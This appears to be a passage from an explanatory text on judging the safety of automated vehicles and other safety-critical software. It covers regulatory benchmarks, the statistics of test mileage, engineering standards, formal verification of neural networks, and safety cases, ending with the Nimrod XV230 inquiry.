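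The average death rate also depends on the roads. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that in Pennsylvania the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. Automated cars that drive only on quiet streets in good weather can therefore look safer than the average driver without driving any better.

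Better safety equipment can also hide worse driving by the automation. Suppose every automated car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The fleet might have 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers do, even though each of its cars would be safer with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis by Goodall (2023) in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with it on than with it off. A fair benchmark would be a person driving a similar car on the same roads in the same weather. Koopman and Widen think analysts could calculate this benchmark, but only with detailed crash data for each combination of conditions.

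### The careful and competent driver in British law

British law sets a higher standard than the average human driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Act defines travelling "safely" only as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", so the statement has to explain most of what "safely" means.

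The Department for Transport's draft of June 2026 sets the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department argues that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. It rejected a higher standard, partly because nobody has defined one that can be measured and partly because it expected a stricter rule to delay the cars and their benefits.

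The draft sets no numerical safety target. The department considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits of the car's design. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. London and Danks's criticism of the human driving test applies to this assumption. A car that signals correctly and keeps its distance in front of an examiner may still fail in a rare situation that no examiner tested.

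"Careful and competent" is also vague. When the Dutch vehicle authority assesses automated lane keeping, it interprets the phrase as the skill of a driver who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), members of the public found the phrase ambiguous but broadly accepted it once they understood that it meant better than average. When they discussed particular crashes, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, a standard that would allow almost no crashes if applied consistently.

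The standard is not yet in force. The consultation was open until 9 September 2026. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, the technology industry's trade body, supports the draft but asks for more guidance. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Under the Act, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses approve the statement. Pilot services can start sooner because their vehicles are approved under older laws, although any service that carries paying passengers also needs a separate permit. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, the driving systems in these pilots must already be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

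A United Nations forum adopted the same standard in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, The Korea Herald reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it interprets the term "careful and competent driver" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

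European Union rules (EUR-Lex) require the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of carefully driven cars where these are available. This lets the criteria fit the vehicle and the conditions it operates in, which is reasonable because no single measure suits both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. But Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer, for instance by counting only crashes that were mostly the car's fault. A regulator therefore has to check the choice of baseline as well as the car's performance against it.

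### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law instead requires employers and operators to make a risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second radar would cost a fleet £50 million and prevent ten deaths, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £20 million, so the radar would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator must fit it unless £50 million is grossly disproportionate to £20 million. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has set no fixed ratio for deciding this. The operator would have to fit the radar if the regulator required spending up to three times the benefit (£60 million), but not if the limit were twice the benefit (£40 million).

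This test does not compare the car with human drivers. A car ten times as safe as a person would fail it if the maker had left out a cheap improvement. The regulator also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefit, and for members of the public it suggested a limit of about 1 death in 10,000 people a year. About 1 in 8,700 people died on American roads in 2016. The limit was meant for industrial hazards, so it does not strictly apply, but it suggests that the average American driver is a lenient benchmark.

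ALARP is less helpful for deciding whether a new kind of machine should exist. A maker can use it to decide when to stop improving a design, and the answer depends on what improvements cost today. If making a poor machine safer is very expensive, its risk may already be as low as reasonably practicable. A regulator would therefore need to combine ALARP with a limit on total risk, as the Health and Safety Executive does.

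### No worse than what it replaces

French railways have long required a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the one it replaces. For a privately owned car, this rule is close to the average-driver standard. The two standards differ when a machine replaces something other than an average driver. A driverless minibus that drew passengers away from ordinary buses, which are much safer than cars, could be safer than most drivers and still make its passengers' journeys more dangerous. A prescription system in Utah might replace a visit to a doctor, an emergency refill from a pharmacist, or no treatment at all. With the same error rate, it could be worse than seeing a doctor but better than no treatment.

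The comparison also has to cover the features that made the old system safe. American law let AECL sell the Therac-25 as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, although the company had replaced hardware interlocks with software. If the existing system is unsafe, the criterion permits a new one that is equally unsafe. The criterion works best as a minimum, with ALARP requiring the maker to do better where it can.

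### Passing on average while some people lose

Regulators who apply any of these criteria only to totals can miss a shift in risk. In the invented cases below, both machines reduce total harm by at least a fifth.

| People harmed in a year | Before | With the machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people in cars | 70 | 35 | −50% |
| Deaths of pedestrians | 30 | 45 | +50% |
| **All road deaths** | **100** | **80** | **−20%** |
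| Missed diagnoses among 9,000 patients in the larger group | 450 | 270 | −40% |
| Missed diagnoses among 1,000 patients in the smaller group | 50 | 100 | +100% |
| **All missed diagnoses** | **500** | **370** | **−26%** |

The car halves the danger to people in cars but kills 15 more pedestrians. The diagnostic program lowers the error rate from 5 to 3 percent in the larger group but raises it from 5 to 10 percent in the smaller one. This could happen if the program was trained mainly on data from patients in the larger group. A regulator who looked only at the totals would approve both machines.

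A European Commission ethics report from 2020, which Koopman and Widen discuss, recommended that no category of road user should face more danger even if total harm falls. Under the EU's rules, protecting people outside a fully automated vehicle must not be subordinated to protecting those inside. The British draft is weaker because vehicles would have to avoid only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say their law firm objects to another principle, that cars should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and disabled people. They think this wording falls short of the careful and competent standard.

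A strict rule against any increase would keep the car in the table off the road, and 20 more people would die each year. That is hard to defend if nobody can improve the car. But a maker can often reduce the danger to one group without giving up much, for example by having the car drive more slowly where people are walking. The strict rule gives the maker a reason to try, whereas a test based on totals does not.

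### How much safer people want machines to be

Several surveys suggest that people want machines to be clearly safer than humans. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2018), who found that people might tolerate a driverless car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept one only if it were about a hundred times as safe.

Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK by the consultancy DG Cities. It asked whether they would use a driverless car at various levels of safety, compared with a competent and careful driver:

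| Safety of the car | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The British minimum would therefore leave most people unwilling to ride. But the survey measured willingness to use a car, and someone who refuses to ride in one may still think it should be legal. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by just 10 percent rather than not at all.

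Most people also underestimate how dangerous the roads are. Official figures show that 29,711 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, but the average guess in the first survey was 11,402. If autonomous cars halved the real figure, about 14,900 people a year would still be killed or seriously injured, which would look like an increase to somebody who believed the guess. People may therefore demand very safe machines partly because they underestimate the harm done by human drivers. They may also have reasonable concerns that a death rate does not measure, such as whether the victims had any choice. A government has some reason to ask for a margin of safety, because the cars cannot save lives if people refuse to use them, but these surveys do not establish how large the margin should be.

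### How many miles it takes

Suppose a regulator chooses a lenient standard and requires autonomous cars to be only as safe as the average American driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they meet it.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in one mile of driving. The chance of driving a mile without a death is *R* = 1 − *F*. If every mile is equally dangerous and independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ. This is also the chance that a car no safer than the benchmark would get through the test by luck. The *confidence* that a test without deaths provides is one minus that chance:

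*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below *F* takes about 3/*F* trials without a failure. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile, so the test would require 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

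This test would also often reject cars that are at least as safe as the average driver, because a single death means failure. A car as safe as the average driver would pass only 5 percent of the time. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would fail 78 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would fail 26 percent of the time.

A regulator could instead let the test continue after a death and estimate the car's death rate. The estimate becomes more precise as the number of deaths grows. To get within 20 percent of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, the test needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence. A car with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

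Kalra and Paddock also give a formula for how far a car must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. The last three rows of this table apply it to cars that are actually 50, 20 or 10 percent safer. Even after driving the listed distance, each car would have only about an even chance of being shown to be safer.

| What the test is meant to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
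| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Better than human drivers, if the car is 50 percent safer | 500 million | 23 years |
| Better than human drivers, if the car is 20 percent safer | 5 billion | 230 years |
| Better than human drivers, if the car is 10 percent safer | 22 billion | 1,000 years |

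The last row shows a serious problem for the permissive rule in Kalra and Groves's model, because a regulator could not use test driving to determine when cars had become 10 percent safer.

Stricter criteria require more driving. Showing that a car is five times as safe as the average driver would take 1.4 billion miles without a death, and showing that it is a hundred times as safe would take 27 billion. If pedestrians made up a fifth of road deaths, showing that their risk had not risen would take five times as many miles as the basic test. The mileage also depends on the benchmark. Koopman and Widen put the British death rate at one per 192 million miles, and showing that a car matches it would take 575 million miles without a death.

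A larger fleet of ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but testing on that scale is already a form of release. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance.

Frequent harms are much easier to measure than rare ones. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher. Driverless fleets have driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers. Inferring that a car with fewer injuries will also cause fewer deaths assumes that the ratio between the two is the same as for human drivers. It might not be, since a program that is excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions could still fail badly at high speed. Koopman and Widen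 consider it an open question how accurately injury rates predict deaths.

By the same formula, many decisions outside driving need a manageable amount of testing. Showing that a prescription system makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 renewals in a row without one. Utah's first two phases cover only 1,250 patients, but the state could reach 3,000 with a modest pilot. The result would be reliable only if doctors recognised every dangerous error and the patients resembled those who use the system later.

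### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that software is this reliable. By the shortcut above, showing this would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the program, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

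Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to record how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, and to project the trend forward. They found that this would still take far too long at such low failure rates. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would rarely fail together. But in an earlier experiment, programs written separately had often failed on the same inputs, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

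Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that someone who starts with almost no opinion about how often a program fails, then sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it only about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. To expect a billion hours without failure, that person would need to have seen about a billion already, or to have very strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including good design methods and experience with similar programs, and did not think they could be strong enough.

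They recommended building systems that depend less on software. Suppose a radiation machine's program makes a dangerous error less than once in 100,000 hours, and a separate circuit fails to stop the beam less than once in 10,000 attempts. If those failures are independent, a patient receives an overdose less than once in a billion hours. A hundred machines could test the program's error rate in about four months, and a technician could test the circuit with 30,000 trials. Independence is still an assumption, but it is more plausible for a program and a simple circuit than for two programs. AECL's final correction to the Therac-25 added such a circuit.

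This solution is harder to apply to a driverless car, since no simple circuit can recognise that a car is about to turn into the path of a cyclist. But driving needs less extreme reliability than aviation. Assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour, human driving causes about one death every 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures. Large fleets can eventually gather enough evidence to check a car against that rate, but no test programme could gather enough to check against the aviation limit.

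### Counting what engineers already know

RAND's formula leaves out evidence from careful design, tests on closed tracks and experience with earlier models. *Bayesian inference* can include this evidence in a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible death rate is before the test, which is then updated with the results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new machine, and a convenient choice can make a weak test look convincing.

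*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of belief from an assessor, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate." The method then assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits the statement. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

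A simple version of the calculation shows what such a statement is worth. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the death rate is no higher than a target ε, which is below the human rate *F*. The most pessimistic prior gives a probability of θ to a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining probability to a rate just above *F*. Each mile without a death then favours the safe possibility slightly. To reach a confidence of *C* that the car is no worse than human drivers, the cars must drive about

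*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*F* − ε)

miles without a death. With *C* at 95 percent and ε at a tenth of the human rate, the results are:

| Prior confidence that the car is at least ten times as safe as human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Good evidence gathered beforehand can therefore cut the driving required by nearly three quarters from RAND's 275 million miles, but a doubtful assessor needs more miles than RAND's formula gives. In the last row, the assessor starts out sure enough to need no test at all, which is safe only if that confidence is justified. Anyone who had accepted AECL's estimate that the Therac-25 would almost never select the wrong energy would have seen no reason to test the machine. The method shows how a prior affects the amount of testing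 required, but somebody independent still has to examine the evidence behind the prior, which might include a mathematical proof about part of the program.

### What simulation and scenario tests add

Most miles are uneventful, so testers learn little from them. *Scenario tests* concentrate on the dangerous moments, on a track or in a computer simulation. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles of city driving. To show that a car hits the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such cases, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a collision. It would take 3 billion miles on ordinary roads to meet that many, but a simulator might run all 30,000 in a day.

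To turn such results into a death rate, engineers multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance that the car causes a death in it, then add up the results. Every part of this sum can be wrong. The simulated pedestrian may move more predictably than a real one, or the simulated camera may see better in rain. The engineers may have misjudged how often people step out from behind vans. The sum also includes only the situations that somebody listed. If unlisted situations cause one death per 100 million miles, a car that performs perfectly in every listed one is still about as dangerous as the average driver.

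Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains how the draft UN rules addressed the first of these problems. They combined simulation with track and road tests and required makers to show that their simulation tools are credible. A maker can do this by running the same scenario on a track and in the simulator and comparing the results. This helps only with scenarios that can be staged safely, and it does not make the list of scenarios complete. Road driving remains the main way to find what the list left out, although by Kalra and Paddock's numbers it will reveal the rarest dangers only slowly.

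Some of these dangers would also violate the assumption that each mile is independent. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that disables traffic signals across a city, or a faulty update that reaches every car. Such an event could cause many serious crashes within hours, because all the cars run the same program. If a fleet has driven 275 million miles without such an event, those miles provide no evidence of how it would perform in one.

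### What an update does to earlier evidence

These calculations all assume that the software stays the same throughout the test. Koopman points out that every software update, perhaps as often as once a week, could invalidate earlier experience, as could changes in the surroundings. If RAND's hundred cars received a new version every week, each version would drive only about 420,000 miles. To finish a 275-million-mile test of one version within a week, a company would need about 65,000 cars.

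Discarding all the earlier evidence after a small change, such as a corrected map, would be wasteful, but keeping all of it would be reckless because a short edit can introduce a serious fault. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor keep some of it. If an assessor was 95 percent confident that the old version was at least ten times as safe as human drivers, and is 90 percent confident that the update did not make it worse, they can be about 85 percent confident that the new version is also at least ten times as safe, provided the two judgements are independent. To restore 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than a human driver, the fleet would have to drive another 119 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars more than five years.

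## Engineering standards, mathematical proof and the safety case

A company that updates its cars every week cannot test-drive each new version for five years to restore confidence in it. Whoever approves such a machine has to rely partly on other evidence, such as how carefully engineers built it and what they can prove about it. Makers of aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants have long worked this way, because they cannot run tests long enough to reveal very rare failures.

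### Taking more care where a failure would do more harm

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own version of it. Engineers who follow it start by estimating how often a hazard will arise and how often people could tolerate harm from it. The gap between these two figures determines the *safety integrity level* (SIL) required of the system that has to prevent the harm.

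Suppose a radiation machine's program commands a dangerous beam once every ten years, and the hospital would tolerate one overdose every 50,000 years. A separate circuit that cuts off the beam must then fail no more than once in 5,000 attempts, which is within the range for SIL 3.

| Level | Chance that a rarely used safety function fails when needed | Dangerous failures of a function in constant use |
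|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

For hardware, engineers can calculate these figures from records of how often components break. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, not because it wears out. For software, the standard therefore prescribes ways of working, which become stricter as the level rises. Nobody has shown that following the rules for SIL 4 produces a program that fails less than once in 100 million hours.

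The standard also lets makers reuse older software that is "proven in use". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on an email list for safety engineers, thinks the requirements for this are weak. AECL reasoned similarly when it offered the Therac-25's hours of use as evidence that the software was sound.

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software. It sets no failure rates for programs. Engineers first judge the worst effect that a failure of the program could have on the aircraft, and this determines how many objectives they must meet:

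| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
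| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program may fire a beam only if the turntable is in place, the dose is set and the door is shut. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough to satisfy the rule for level A: one with all three conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. If the beam fires only in the first test, each check works. Tests that satisfy the rule could still miss an error that depends on timing, like the one in Tyler.

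DO-178C also requires *traceability*, meaning that every requirement is linked to the code that implements it and every piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers can then find missing functions and code that nobody asked for. But the process starts with a judgement about how much harm a failure could do, and a team that underestimates the harm will take too little care. AECL's fault tree left out software errors, so a software level based on it would have been far too low.

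### Why learned programs do not fit

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by *weights* and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Engineers can trace the few lines of code that multiply and add, but a car's ability to recognise a cyclist comes from its weights, and no single weight implements the requirement to stop for cyclists. Processing a single image can run every line of the network's code, so engineers can achieve full code coverage and still know almost nothing about what the network has learned.

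Older safety arguments assume that engineers know what a system is meant to do before they build it. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of large AI models discover many capabilities only after training. It adds that an application may depend on a model that another company can change without notice, so the version in use may not be the one that somebody checked.

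Three newer documents address parts of this problem for vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera and the car fails to detect a pedestrian. ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, doesn't cover such cases because it deals with malfunctions. Engineers who use ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger these failures and try to reduce both the known dangerous situations and the unknown ones, which they have to find by searching and test driving.

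UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the maker of a fully autonomous product to write a safety case and have an independent assessor review it. The case must address a long list of matters, such as how people behave around the vehicle and what happens after an update. The standard sets no pass mark and requires no road test, so a maker can meet it with a complete and coherent argument, but a regulator still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

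ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers cannot trace each weight in a neural network to a requirement, so the document has them set requirements for the training data and for the network's measured performance. For example, if a car must stop for wheelchair users at night, developers have to show that the data include enough examples of wheelchair users at night and that the network detects them.

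Performance figures of this kind are not enough to show that a car is safe. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 camera frames. If the misses are scattered, the car detects the person in the next frame and nothing happens. If the detector never recognises people carrying large boxes, it may miss the same person in every frame until the car hits them, yet the overall miss rate could be the same. Experts at a 2024 seminar, reported by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, concluded that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms, since only the whole system can be safe. They found no agreed method for working out how safe the system is from the performance of its components.

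### What a proof about a program establishes

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a given range, whereas a test checks only one input at a time.

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 without drivers, uses software that was mathematically proved to meet its safety requirements. Engineers wrote those requirements in mathematical notation, refined them in steps into about 86,000 lines of code, and proved that each step agreed with the one before. Later testing found no errors in that code. But trains run on a closed track, where engineers can state exactly what must never happen, such as two trains being in the same section.

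Researchers trying to prove properties of neural networks have most often studied ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft. Developers of an early prototype trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It then scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

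In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University presented Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone, with the drone moving at 980 feet a second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

Each network has 300 units in its inner layers and about 13,300 weights and other adjustable numbers. A unit passes on its total if the total is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. If engineers knew which each unit would do, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method could determine whether any input in the range gives the forbidden answer. But 300 units with two possibilities each make 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

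Reluplex avoids most of them. It looks for an input that breaks the property while ignoring some of the units' rules, then repairs the rules one at a time, and considers both possibilities for a unit only when repairs keep failing. Newer tools also calculate the range of each unit's total. If a unit's total is 2*x* − *y* + 1, where *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1, the total is never below 2, so the tool can ignore the case in which the unit outputs zero.

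Reluplex proved the head-on property for 42 of the networks in just under eight hours, splitting the problem about 1,240 times per network on average. For another property, it found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice. A failed proof can therefore help engineers by giving them an exact situation in which the system goes wrong.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. Better tools have still extended the method to much larger networks. By 2025 the field's annual competition had included problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

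The properties proved for image classifiers are much weaker than the ACAS Xu property, which covers every head-on encounter within a range of distances and speeds. Typically, the proof shows only that the network will give one particular photograph the same label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Nobody can write a property like the ACAS Xu one for a camera, because that would require a mathematical definition of which possible images contain a pedestrian. The experts whose views Troubitsyna and colleagues reported thought that formal models of such networks were unlikely ever to become feasible. They saw more promise in proofs about the parts of a car that plan its path and about *monitors*, simple programs that check the network's decisions and override dangerous ones.

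### How the model of the world can be wrong

A proof about one piece of advice also does not show that a whole flight is safe. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran followed the prototype ACAS Xu networks through complete encounters, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next. Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that only flies straight, they found encounters that ended in collisions. The earlier proofs were correct, but they did not establish that the aircraft would avoid colliding.

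Proofs can also fail because many treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT constructed inputs for which rounding made image classifiers break properties that a verifier had reported as proved. Engineers can fix this by including rounding in the proof, which takes more computing but is easier than fixing wrong assumptions about the physical world.

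A rule for following distance, published in 2017 by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, illustrates the difficulty. If a car always keeps at least this distance, it will not hit the car in front, provided the rule's assumptions are true:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*

Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is its minimum braking after that, and *c* is the front car's maximum braking. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of half a second, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *c*, the safe distance is 40 metres.

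If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3, the safe distance rises to 59 metres. A monitor that still enforces 40 metres will apply its proved rule correctly, but the car may crash. The monitor also needs the front car's position, which usually comes from the same kind of learned program that the monitor is supposed to guard against. A proof can therefore support a decision to release a machine, but somebody has to list the proof's assumptions and find evidence for each.

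### The structure of a safety case

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and the method spread to oil platforms, railways and defence. Its modern form comes from 1990s research, much of it at the University of York, that drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's ideas about how people argue in ordinary life. Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to write safety cases too.

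A safety case has four main elements. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the brakes stop the robot within a metre". *Evidence* is a fact or record that supports a claim, such as a set of brake tests. The *argument* explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proof. The most common way to draw a safety case is *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN). *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes GSN as using rectangles for claims, parallelograms for arguments and circles for evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

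An invented example is a robot that carries medicine along the corridors of one hospital at up to one metre a second. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for this job, on these wards, with staff trained to use it. Three subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not hit people | It detects anybody in its path early enough to stop | A braking calculation, tests of the brake circuit, and 3,000 staged crossings without a collision |
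| It does not hold up emergencies | Staff can move it aside within five seconds | Timed trials with hospital beds, and records of emergency calls during a pilot |
| It does not give medicine to the wrong person | Each drawer opens only for the nurse responsible | Attempts to open drawers with the wrong badge and during power cuts |

The robot needs 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second, so it travels 0.8 metres in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop. A nurse walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers another 1.95 metres in that time. The robot must therefore start to react when she is at least 2.75 metres away, and its laser scanner is set to three metres. The staged crossings give 95 percent confidence that it hits fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who cross its path in the same way.

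All of this evidence depends on the assumption that everybody in the robot's path will interrupt the scanner's beam, which sweeps the corridor 20 centimetres above the floor. Falls are common in hospitals, and a patient who has fallen may be lying with an arm below the beam. The tests provide no evidence about this patient, because everyone in the 3,000 crossings was standing.

Engineers call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*. An *undercutting* defeater, such as the fallen patient, gives reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot drives over a dummy's arm. The maker could answer the doubt about the scanner by adding a bumper near the floor that stops the robot on light contact, then repeating the tests with dummies lying in the corridor.

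Writing out the case also reveals conflicts between the subclaims. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes within three metres will often stand still in a busy corridor, where it can block a resuscitation team. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that no response is always safe for robots in general, since stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The case also needs an argument that the three subclaims cover every serious hazard, but none of them mentions a battery fire.

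### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a duct hot enough to ignite it. Design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

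The Nimrod had a safety case, finished only the year before. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems, which was responsible for the first two phases, left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, was among them. The review also found that, at meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

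The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated Hazard H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Most people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, but nobody heeded this warning.

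In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the crews and mechanics who worked with the aircraft had no part in its safety case, and that very few even knew there was one. He found similar failings in other military safety cases. Consultants often wrote them at great length, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the procedure but seldom asked whether the argument was good. A public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

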